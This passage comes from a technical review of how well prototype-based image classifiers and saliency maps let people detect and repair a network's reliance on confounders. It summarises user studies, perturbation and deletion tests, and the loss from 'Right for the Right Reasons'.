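A newer method, *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026), also makes prototypes clearer. It explains an already trained classifier with pictures from an image generator, so it needs no photographs from the original dataset. It adjusts the generator's text input until the pictures activate one channel of the classifier and little else. To do this, it maximises purity, which is the channel's value at its strongest location divided by the length of the whole feature vector there. For example, a channel with the value 3 has a purity of 0.6 if the only other active channel has the value 4, and 1 if no other channel is active.

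Borycki and colleagues argue that generated prototypes are semantically clearer than patches cut from photographs, which often include irrelevant background. This may well be true, but the results for ProtoTree are a reason not to assume that people will understand a match just because the prototype is clear. A generated picture shows what activates one channel and almost no others. In a real photograph, the same channel may respond more weakly to something else, and purity on generated pictures doesn't show how often that happens. Researchers have to test people on real photographs to find out whether they can anticipate these weaker responses.

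*DisParQ*, from October 2026, includes a test of this kind. The method learns a dictionary of 1,024 visual concepts, without class labels, on top of an unchanged general-purpose vision network. It assigns each image location to exactly one concept and uses at most 16 concepts per image. The researchers compared it with PIP-Net and with CFM, which takes its concepts from a network trained on images and text.

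The 120 participants saw prototypes for birds, cars and a set of ImageNet objects with labelled parts. They rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each prototype captured the same part. They also chose which of four marked regions in a new image corresponded to the prototype. DisParQ received significantly higher consistency ratings than PIP-Net and CFM. Participants chose the right region 69 per cent of the time with DisParQ, 60 per cent with PIP-Net and 53 per cent with CFM. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

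These results are the most relevant to debugging because people had to choose a region before learning where the prototype matched. To correct for guessing, we can assume that people either recognised the region or chose at random. On that assumption, they recognised it in about 59 per cent of cases with DisParQ, 47 per cent with PIP-Net and 37 per cent with CFM. So people can learn a good deal from prototypes, more than the near-zero correlation for ProtoTree suggests, but an auditor who relied on such predictions would often be wrong.

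The percentages also depend on the choice of the three wrong regions, since a head is easier to tell from a wheel or a wing than from a neck. The study did not test the original ProtoPNet, so its figure could be higher or lower than PIP-Net's 60 per cent.

An auditor who finds the right region also needs to know what the prototype responds to within it. Someone who correctly points to a bird's head may still not know whether the prototype responds to the head's colour, its outline or the water around it. Deleting the prototype would have different consequences in each case.

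## Computational tests of what prototype similarity responds to

The similarity gap can arise because a network scores two patches as similar based on something people do not notice, or because the display shows a different part of the picture from the one the network compared. Rating studies cannot easily separate these causes, because participants see only the display. Researchers can learn more by changing a picture's pixels and measuring the effect on the score.

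### Crafted noise that moves a match

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that people can understand ProtoPNet only if it gives two patches a high similarity score exactly when people see the patches as similar. They tested each half of this condition in one experiment, using CUB and three underlying networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19).

To find patches that score high without looking alike, they took a correctly classified photograph and one of its best-matching prototypes, such as a head that matched the bird's head. They then searched for noise that would move the match to the stomach. Let $S$ be the grid cells where the prototype originally matched, $T$ the target cells and $s_c$ the similarity score in cell $c$. The search looks for the noise $\delta$ that maximises

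$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{c\in T}s_c(x+\delta)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c\in S}s_c(x+\delta),\qquad |\delta_i|\le\frac{8}{255}$$

The limit allows each colour value in the photograph $x$ to change by about 3 per cent of its range, a change people can hardly see. In the published examples, the head prototype matched the stomach with a very high score, and the network still classified the bird correctly.

Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often this works by attacking 200 correctly classified photographs per network. They succeeded on 99.5 per cent of them with ResNet-18 and 93 per cent with ResNet-34. The criterion was lenient, because they tried the five best-matching prototypes on each photograph and counted a success if they moved at least one. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 41 per cent per prototype would produce the 93 per cent.

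Training the networks on similarly perturbed images (adversarial training) reduced the success rates to 34 and 27 per cent. But it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent with ResNet-18 and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent with ResNet-34.

The experiment shows that a similarity score can be high without visible resemblance. It does not measure how often this happens in unaltered photographs, so the result matters most where someone has a motive to deceive the auditor.

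### Compression as a hidden confounder

The other experiment tested a difference in image quality between classes, which can arise without an attacker when a developer collects different classes from different sources. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed their training photographs as JPEG files at 20 per cent quality. After training, they compared the scores for compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs.

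The compressed and uncompressed images look almost the same to a person. Yet in the published examples, the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply without the compression, and other prototypes often took the top ranks. Accuracy, shown in the table in per cent, also dropped. In the "matching" columns, the test photographs of the same 100 species are compressed.

| Network | Ordinary training, original photos | 100 species compressed, matching photos | 100 species compressed, original photos | Random compression, matching photos | Random compression, original photos |
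|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

Half of the species have identical photographs in both test sets, so the whole drop in average accuracy comes from the other half. Accuracy on those species must have fallen by about twice the average drop, or about 71 points with ResNet-18, 72 with ResNet-34 and 63 with VGG-19.

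Compression had become a confounder. It raised accuracy above that of ordinary training when the test photographs were also compressed, so a developer who tested on data from the same sources would have seen an improvement. Inspecting the prototypes would not have revealed the problem, because they still showed recognisable parts of birds.

The training data in this experiment rewarded the networks for using compression, so the result does not show that ordinary prototype networks depend on it to the same degree. When Hoffmann and colleagues instead gave every training image a 50 per cent chance of compression, the accuracy gap nearly disappeared, and accuracy on the original photographs fell by at most two points. The similarity scores became much less erratic, though some of the problem remained. A developer would have to suspect compression before using this remedy.

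### Colour, shape or texture

If location alone does not explain a match, describing the relevant visual property might help. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) tried to do this for ProtoPNet. They altered one property of a photograph at a time and measured how much the similarity score fell in the cell that had originally matched.

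Five alterations each change one visual property of the picture. Shifting the colours changes hue, mixing the picture with its greyscale version lowers saturation, and mixing it with a uniform grey lowers contrast. Warping it along a sine wave distorts shapes, and a denoising filter smooths away texture. A large drop in the similarity score suggests that the altered property mattered for the match.

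Nauta and colleagues measure a visual feature's overall importance to a prototype by averaging the drops in similarity score over all training images, weighted by each image's original score. Suppose a prototype matches one image with a score of 4 and another with a score of 0.5, and smoothing the texture lowers the first score by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. The plain average drop is 1.0, but the weighted average is $(4\times2+0.5\times0)/4.5\approx1.8$. The weighting keeps images that lack the part from hiding the texture's importance.

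One prototype of the spotted catbird, a green bird with a dotted pattern, scored high on a patch of another species with different colours. The test found that the match depended on texture, contrast and shape, not hue, so the network was apparently matching the dots. Without the test, a person might assume that the prototype detects green plumage and call the match a mistake.

The drops in similarity are hard to compare across properties because their size depends on how strongly each filter alters the picture. A stronger colour shift might have made hue look more important than texture. The filters also overlap, since smoothing fine texture removes some local contrast. The method is more reliable for comparing two prototypes on the same property than for ranking the properties of one prototype.

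The five categories are also broad. If a network relied on compression artefacts, the result of this test might be "texture", which a developer would probably take to mean feathers.

### The area behind a grid cell

The patches that ProtoPNet and ProtoTree display may be in the wrong place. Both choose a patch by stretching their grid of scores over the photograph, which treats each cell as describing the tile directly beneath it. In a 7 by 7 grid over 224 by 224 pixels, a tile is 32 pixels wide and covers about 2 per cent of the picture.

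The area that can influence a cell, its receptive field, is much larger. Its width follows from the layers of the network. Let $r$ be the width of the receptive field before a layer, $k$ the width of the layer's filter and $j$ the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells. After the layer, the width is

$$r_{\text{new}}=r+(k-1)\,j$$

VGG-16 has five blocks. Each contains two or three layers with filters 3 cells wide, followed by a pooling layer that combines 2 by 2 cells and doubles $j$. The calculation starts from a single pixel, with $r=1$ and $j=1$. The first two layers widen the receptive field to 3 and then 5 pixels, and pooling widens it to 6. The next four blocks widen it to 16, 44, 100 and 212 pixels. A cell in the middle of the grid can therefore depend on 90 per cent of the photograph. The same calculation for ResNet-34 gives 899 pixels, so every cell can depend on every pixel.

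These widths are upper limits, and most of the influence usually comes from a much smaller area. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) estimated the size of that area by blacking out the most influential pixels of the images that prototypes came from. For a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-50, the average score fell below a fifth of its original value before 2 per cent of the image was black. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet built on VGG-19, the same drop took about 7 per cent. Prototypes can thus depend mainly on small areas, as intended, but those areas may lie outside the patch that the person sees.

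### Patches drawn in the wrong place

Xu-Darme and colleagues used the same kind of deletion to test whether a display method finds the pixels responsible for a match. The method ranks an image's pixels by their importance to the match. They blacked out the highest-ranked pixels in steps, up to 2 per cent of the image, and recorded how much of the similarity score remained. If the method has found the right pixels, little of the score should remain.

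They compared the networks' own displays with two saliency methods and with random pixels. Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP) was the more faithful of the two saliency methods in most tests. It passes the similarity score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. They also checked how often the highlighted pixels missed the bird, counting a miss when less than 5 per cent of them lay on it. The table shows the results for networks built on ResNet-50 and trained on CUB. The first number in each pair is for the prototypes and the second is for the matching patches in test photographs.

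| Network | Display | Average share of the score left | Highlighted pixels miss the bird (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Its own | 0.39 / 0.71 | 2.1 / 8.8 |
| ProtoPNet | PRP | 0.31 / 0.61 | 1.4 / 8.0 |
| ProtoPNet | Random pixels | 0.77 / 0.93 | not reported |
| ProtoTree | Its own | 0.98 / 0.95 | 35.4 / 51.9 |
| ProtoTree | PRP | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| ProtoTree | Random pixels | 0.99 / 0.98 | not reported |

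ProtoTree's default display was barely better than choosing pixels at random. It made more than a third of the prototypes look like background, whereas PRP placed all but one of them on the bird. An auditor who trusted the default display would have suspected about 70 of the roughly 200 prototypes, nearly all wrongly.

ProtoPNet did better, perhaps because Xu-Darme and colleagues had cropped its photographs to the bird, leaving less background to highlight by mistake. On uncropped photographs of cars, deleting the pixels highlighted in ProtoPNet's own display left 88 per cent of the similarity score for test patches. Deleting random pixels left 94 per cent, and deleting the pixels highlighted by PRP left 68 per cent.

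The longer version of the paper, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), illustrates the difference on one image. Removing pixels in the order given by the network's own display barely changed the score, while removing 0.5 per cent of the image in the order given by PRP cut it to about 2 per cent of its original value.

The patches that people usually see probably miss the bird less often than these percentages suggest, because Xu-Darme and colleagues used only the top 2 per cent of pixels, while ProtoPNet's rectangle covers at least 5 per cent and is more likely to include some of the bird. But a larger rectangle can still mislead people if the part of the bird inside it did not produce the score.

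Participants in *HIVE* saw ProtoTree's default patches, so the near-zero correlation between their similarity ratings and the network's scores may be largely due to misplaced patches. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that ProtoTree's measure of similarity differs from the participants' own sense of it.

PRP is a post hoc saliency method, so a network that is interpretable by design seems to need a post hoc explanation to show people which parts it compares. Switching to PRP requires no retraining, but it corrects only the visualization and doesn't change the similarity score.

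### Changing only what lies outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They drew a box around the best match in each CUB test photograph and searched for changes outside the box that would lower the prototype's score. If the score depended only on the contents of the box, no change outside it could lower the score.

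The box was the smallest rectangle around the top 10 per cent of values in the enlarged score map. The table shows the effect of the attack on networks built on ResNet-34, averaged over three training runs. The box shift is the share of the combined area of the old and new boxes that lies in only one of them. The last two columns give results for the best variant of each network after the researchers changed its training.

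| Network | Box shift (%) | Drop in score (%) | Accuracy before and after attack (%) | Drop in score, changed training (%) | Accuracy before and after attack, changed training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 76.4 / 68.2 | 1.7 | 76.5 / 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 81.6 / 75.8 | 0.1 | 82.6 / 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 80.8 / 76.0 | 8.4 | 81.2 / 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 82.5 / 70.4 | 1.7 | 82.9 / 78.0 |

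Because ProtoPNet's score is logarithmic, a 24 per cent drop reflects a much larger change in distance. In the toy example with the woodpecker, it would lower the head's score from 4.61 to about 3.5, which corresponds to three times the squared distance. For the same reason, the drops are not comparable between networks that compute similarity differently. ProtoTree's score fell by only 6.5 per cent, but its accuracy fell the most.

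These are worst cases, since an ordinary change of background would rarely lower the score as much as a targeted search does, but they show that the box does not fully explain the score. Sacha and colleagues also trained ProtoPNet on VGG-16, which has a narrower receptive field, and the drop in score shrank from 23.7 to 7.0 per cent. That fits the calculation above, though the two architectures differ in other ways, and accuracy with VGG-16 was only 71 per cent.

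They tested two changes to training. The simpler one covers random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training images, so the network learns not to rely on distant context. The other runs each image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the box masked, and penalises differences between the two maps of similarity scores. The second change lengthens training by about 40 per cent.

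Random masking alone reduced ProtoPNet's drop in score to 5.0 per cent and raised its accuracy to 78.6 per cent. It also gave the best overall result for TesNet. Neither change helped ProtoPool much. For ProtoPNet and TesNet, masking looks worthwhile even for developers uninterested in explanations. Masking makes the box more trustworthy, but people may still find the patches inside it dissimilar.

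### Consistency and stability scores

*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) uses the labelled body parts in CUB to check prototypes automatically. The method draws a 72-by-72-pixel square around a prototype's strongest match and lists the labelled parts inside it. A prototype is consistent if the same part lies inside the square in at least 80 per cent of the test photographs of its class.

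The stability score, which uses the same squares, is the average share of photographs for which the list of parts stays exactly the same after random noise is added. The noise is not designed to fool the network, so this test is closer to normal use than the head-on-stomach experiment. The following results, in per cent, are for networks built on ResNet-34.

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
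|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 | 81.1 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8 |
| Revised ProtoPNet | 52.9 | 66.3 | 82.3 |
| The same, with score aggregation | 67.5 | 69.9 | 83.6 |
| The same, with feature alignment as well | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 |

Across five underlying networks, only 15 to 32 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of them are not interpretable, which goes too far because the square's position comes from the same stretched grid of scores that Xu-Darme and colleagues found unreliable. A low score may mean that a prototype switches between parts, that the display puts the square in the wrong place, or that the part is often hidden by the bird.

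A prototype can score highly for consistency while responding to a different body part each time, because a square that covers a tenth of the picture can hold the eye, the beak and the throat together. The scores also don't measure whether the matched patches look alike. TesNet's consistency was more than three times ProtoPNet's, but the participants in Davoodi and colleagues' experiments found only slightly more of its matches similar. The comparison is rough because those experiments used other networks and more datasets, but it suggests that responding consistently to one body part does little to make two patches look alike.

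Huang and colleagues added two modules to raise the scores. Score aggregation computes each class score only from that class's prototypes. Feature alignment makes the pattern of similarities between cells in a deep layer resemble the pattern in a shallow layer, where each cell still depends on a small area of the image. Both modules helped, but the largest gain came from an earlier revision of ProtoPNet's basic training, which raised consistency from 15.1 to 52.9 per cent.

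That revision included a new similarity function, the inner product, which Huang and colleagues took from TesNet. Sacha and colleagues removed TesNet's special training penalties and found it just as resistant to changes outside the box, so they suspected that the resistance came from its similarity function. Neither team changed only the similarity function, but together their results suggest that some of the original ProtoPNet's weaknesses come from its distance-based score and do not affect all prototype networks.

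A network may not need to learn its prototypes during training to do well on these measures. Using simply trained models, *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports consistency 4 to 9 points higher and stability 11 to 24 points higher than earlier methods, each on four underlying networks.

Elhadri and colleagues, in their survey of work up to 2025, still list the gap between human and network similarity as unresolved. They describe consistency, stability and misalignment scores as simplified substitutes that work poorly for comparing different models, and they find no agreement on how to evaluate these explanations. Two of the newer remedies address different problems, and a developer may need both. ProtoPFaith addresses the display by replacing the stretched grid with a calculation of each pixel's contribution to the match. LucidPPN addresses the meaning of the score by separating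 colour from shape and texture, but it does not separate shape from texture.

### Telling the two causes apart

A developer who sees two dissimilar patches with a high similarity score can black out the displayed patch in the test photograph and run the network again. If the score hardly changes, the patch was probably in the wrong place, and the developer should redraw both patches with a more faithful method before judging the prototype. With ProtoTree's default display, deleting every prototype that seemed to show background would have removed a third of the model, although only one of them actually responded to background.

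If the score collapses, the network probably used that area, although a black patch is itself an unusual input that can disturb the network. The mismatch then probably lies in the network's measure of similarity, so redrawing the patch won't help much. The developer can alter the patch's colour, texture or compression and watch the score, but this finds only the properties someone thought to test.

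Patches that look alike also need checking. In the compression experiment, a person would have compared one bird's head with another and found nothing wrong, although the network depended on artefacts throughout the photograph. Testing on photographs from another source would have revealed the problem, because accuracy on the affected species fell by more than 60 points. A layperson judging a single prediction has neither the other photographs nor access to the network, and can judge the patches only by how they look.

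## Whether saliency maps let people find and repair reliance on a confounder

An auditor who wants to find and repair a network's reliance on a confounder can use saliency maps instead of prototypes. The maps are useful only if they make the confounder noticeable and the auditor's correction then changes what the network relies on.

### Five dog classifiers and 54 testers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sorted a classifier's faults by where they arise. Data contamination is a fault in the training set, such as wrong labels or a confounder. Model contamination is damage to the weights, such as when a coding error resets a layer. Test-time contamination occurs when the network receives inputs unlike its training data.

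They then recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80 per cent of whom had experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the network's predictions and saliency maps. They rated whether the network was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

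The maps came from three methods. Gradient maps show how much a small change in each pixel would change the class score. SmoothGrad averages these maps over noisy copies of the photograph, and Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph.

The testers judged a normal ResNet-50 and four faulty cases. For the confounded network, Adebayo and colleagues gave every breed its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a blue sky for Chihuahuas. The test photographs had these backgrounds too, so most of the predictions were probably right. The table gives the median rating, with the mean in brackets.

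| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Confounded | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |

The testers clearly rejected the other three cases: a network trained on random labels, one with a reset top layer, and a normal network applied to unfamiliar breeds. They usually did so because the predictions were wrong, which they could see without a saliency map.

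Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on predictions, but this doesn't fit the results for the confounded network, where most testers said the map had not highlighted the part they expected. The mean rating was lower than for the normal network by 1.5 points with gradient maps and 1.8 points with SmoothGrad, but slightly higher with Integrated Gradients. People's ability to notice the problem therefore seems to depend heavily on the type of map.

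Some testers still recommended the confounded network. The study had no group without maps, and the pasted backgrounds may have looked odd enough to lower the ratings by themselves. But the backgrounds can't fully explain the ratings, because testers who saw Integrated Gradients maps rated the same network significantly higher than those who saw the other two kinds of map.

In a computational test in the same paper, Adebayo and colleagues used a network that classified images as birds or dogs by their sky or bamboo background. They compared its saliency maps with an ideal map that marked only the background, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen of 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. Most maps highlighted the background, but the researchers had to know where the confounder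 was to measure this.

### Known and unknown confounders

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues examined what happens when the auditor doesn't know what to look for (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one confounder to a single class in the training data: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

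The test of whether a network relied on the confounder was to add it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. A network counted as confounded if more than 85 per cent of these pictures switched to the class paired with the confounder. It counted as normal if the share was below 10 per cent for every class and confounder.

They then compared saliency maps using SSIM. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and more than 0.75 high. The table shows the results for the hand X-rays. The gradient methods are plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation is a variant that passes only positive signals back through the network.

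| Maps compared | Tag, gradient methods | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, gradient methods | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded network and ideal map, confounder present | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Confounded and normal network, confounder absent | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| Confounded and normal network, confounder present | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |
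| Normal network and ideal map, confounder present | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 | not reported | not reported |

The first row covers a known confounder. Someone who suspects that the model relies on the tag can pick X-rays that have one, compute the saliency map for the class associated with the tag, and see the tag highlighted. The same check fails for the blur, even though the researchers knew exactly where it was.

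The second row simulates an auditor who doesn't know about the confounder and looks only at pictures without it. If the two networks' maps look alike, nothing warns the auditor. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown confounder. But for the gradient methods the similarity is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. It is unclear whether this difference would help an auditor, because someone with only one network has no second map for comparison. The maps of two normal networks trained from different starting weights might differ as much, and the paper reports no such baseline.

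False alarms are better documented. The maps of normal networks also often highlighted the tag, although these networks did not use it. On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps resembled the ideal map slightly more (0.76) than the confounded network's did (0.71). An auditor therefore could not have concluded from a highlighted tag that the network depended on it. Adding the tag to other pictures and checking whether the predictions changed would have shown whether it did.

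### Whether a warning helped people

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible confounders.

Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, explanations from TCAV or influence functions, or only the predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that someone has illustrated with example pictures. Influence functions rank the training pictures by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

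| Shown with the predictions | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Confounded, not told | Confounded, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw no explanation were inclined to recommend the confounded network, whether or not they had been warned. SmoothGrad maps lowered the median rating from 4 to the midpoint of the scale, which was not enough to make people reject the network. The drop was statistically significant for participants who hadn't been warned, and the warning didn't lower the median any further.

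Only informed people with TCAV gave the confounded network a median rating below the midpoint of the five-point scale. Someone has to choose the concepts for TCAV in advance, so this result is little evidence that it helps people find a confounder nobody has thought of. Medians on a five-point scale are also coarse, so a one-point shift can come from either a small or a large change in the answers.

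People seem to object when a model relies on the wrong features, provided they know the right ones and the explanation is easy to read. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) showed 106 people a simulated classifier learning a rule about three-by-three-pixel images. Participants knew that an image was positive if its two top corners were white, and some also saw red dots marking the two pixels most relevant to the classifier. When the dots settled on the wrong pixels, these participants trusted the classifier less, even though its predictions had become perfect. Explanations of real photographs are much harder to judge, because the auditor has to decide whether a highlight around a dog's feet means the model is using the paws or the grass.

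Neither of the two studies by Adebayo and colleagues tested Grad-CAM. Its coarser maps might be easier to read, but they would presumably be no better at showing a confounder that is not in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes such a case, in which a network had learned to rely on an artificial patch in its training images. Grad-CAM could not reveal the patch on a misclassified test image that did not contain it. The paper's remedy is to find the training images that most influenced the prediction and compute maps for those.

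### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the conclusion that saliency maps contain too little information about unknown confounders, objecting in particular to the SSIM comparisons. In a test with simple shapes, they constructed ideal maps that marked exactly what each network used and random maps of pure noise. The measure for unknown confounders barely distinguished the two, with scores of 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the random ones.

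Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a second neural network. For each of three confounders (a small square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 confounded and 100 normal classifiers. They then trained the second network to tell the two kinds apart, using the saliency maps of 70 classifiers of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Its accuracy was 80 per cent for the square, 83 per cent for the stripe and 72 per cent for the noise, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

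It did well even on pictures without the confounder. It was right 84 to 90 per cent of the time on pictures from the class that had appeared with the confounder in training, and 59 to 69 per cent of the time on pictures from other classes. The maps therefore do change when the confounder is absent, although the earlier study might suggest otherwise.

Auditors may not be able to repeat this result, because the second network was trained on maps from 140 classifiers, each labelled as confounded or normal. The confounded ones all relied on the same confounder as those in the test, so in that sense the confounder was known. An auditor usually has one classifier and no labels, and Cardozo and colleagues think that people often can't see the differences between the maps.

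### Searching through thousands of maps

An auditor who checks only a handful of maps may also happen to pick pictures without the confounder. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that valid-looking maps for some pictures can't rule out a confounder, because not every picture contains it. If 5 per cent of the photographs in a class have a watermark, an auditor who inspects 20 at random has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no watermark.

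Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups the saliency maps of a whole dataset by similarity. It compares pairs of maps and links each map to similar ones. The eigenvectors of a matrix derived from these links describe each map with a few numbers instead of thousands of pixels, and a standard clustering algorithm groups the maps by these numbers. If a network recognises some horses by a photographer's watermark in the corner, the maps for those images form a separate group.

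SpRAy, which sorts saliency maps into groups, found a confounding watermark in a set of horse photographs. Sorting reduces the number of maps that people have to inspect. But a person still has to look at each unusual group and decide whether it reflects a valid feature or a confounder, as *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) argues that human inspection does not scale and introduces an automatic search for confounders in vision transformers, a newer type of network. The search looks for concepts that strongly affect a class score but rarely occur with that class in unbiased data. The paper reports examples for the ImageNet classes "freight car" and "hummingbird". The method makes unknown confounders easier to find if the developer has data in which the confounder and the class do not usually occur together.

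Some recent studies ask people about saliency maps without asking about confounders. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. A map could score well on both ratings without exposing a confounder.

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which people used saliency maps to look for a confounder they had not been told about, though one may exist. The 2022 experiment with 200 people is the most direct evidence found so far. It used old networks, but the difficulty of recognising something unexpected in a map probably doesn't depend much on the network's age.

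### Penalising the use of marked pixels

Once someone has found the confounder, saliency can also serve as a means of repair. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let a person mark the irrelevant pixels of a training image and then penalise the network for reacting to them. Their loss is

$$L=-\sum_n\sum_k y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\right)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

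The first term is the usual cross-entropy, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $k$ and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small. The middle term makes the repair by penalizing the network's sensitivity only to pixels the person has marked as irrelevant. The mask value $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ of image $n$ is marked and 0 otherwise, and the derivative measures how much the prediction would change if that pixel changed slightly.

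Ross and colleagues found that the logarithms work best in practice, and the case of two classes suggests why. Let $z$ be the difference between the two class scores and $p$ the probability of the first class. Then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}=p(1-p)\frac{\partial z}{\partial x},\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[\log p+\log(1-p)\big]=(1-2p)\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}$$

At $p=0.99$, the score's gradient is multiplied by about 0.01 on the left, where the probability is used directly, and by −0.98 on the right, where logarithms are used. If the loss penalised the gradient of the probability itself, the penalty could therefore be very small for a highly confident network, even if its confidence came from a watermark. Using logarithms prevents this, but the penalty then disappears when the network is completely undecided, at $p=0.5$.

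Developers normally choose a weight such as $\lambda_1$ by accuracy on held-out data, but if these data share the confounder, this method will favour a network that uses it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the penalty are of similar size. With a much larger value, the network does not learn from the labels and does no better than guessing.

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without masks, the network got 99.6 per cent of the training images right but only 55 per cent of the test images. With a mask over the square in every training image, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the level of a network trained on ordinary digits. The experiment shows that correct masks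 work, but it didn't test whether people can supply them, because the researchers had added the squares themselves and knew where they were.

The same paper includes a variant for cases where nobody knows the confounder. It trains a network, masks the pixels with the largest gradients and trains another network that must base its predictions on something else. After several rounds, an expert compares the networks and chooses one. On the digits, a single round restored normal accuracy. The expert still has to recognise which network uses sensible features, but comparing several networks may be easier than judging one alone.

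### A repair with a plant biologist

Schramowski and colleagues applied the loss to a real scientific problem. They had photographed small discs of healthy and fungus-infected sugar beet leaf on agar gel. One set of images was ordinary colour photographs, and the other was hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths.

A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached 99 per cent accuracy, which made the researchers suspicious because the task is difficult. They computed Grad-CAM maps and sorted them much as SpRAy does. The maps showed that, for infected leaves, the network was using the agar, which also differed between the two groups. The experts exposed this confounder with saliency maps, but the high accuracy had prompted them to search. A single case also can't show how often such a search would fail.

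To repair the network, the researchers changed the penalty to match Grad-CAM. They applied it to the gradients of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, so $A$ marked cells of the feature maps. A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers turned this decision into masks based on the outline of the leaf tissue and retrained the network.

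The table shows accuracy on the hyperspectral images, averaged so that healthy and infected leaves count equally. For the last two rows, Schramowski and colleagues replaced the background of the test images with a uniform fill to remove the confounder.

| Test images | Before the repair (%) | After the repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99 | 95 |
| Background filled with its average values | 81 | 87 |
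| Background filled with the average values of the whole image | 50 | 82 |

The drop from 99 to 95 per cent is expected for a network that can no longer use a helpful confounder. The results with replaced backgrounds are more important. In the harder test, the original network performed at chance, while the repaired one reached 82 per cent. That is below its 95 per cent on the original images, either because it still partly used the agar or because the filled backgrounds were unfamiliar.

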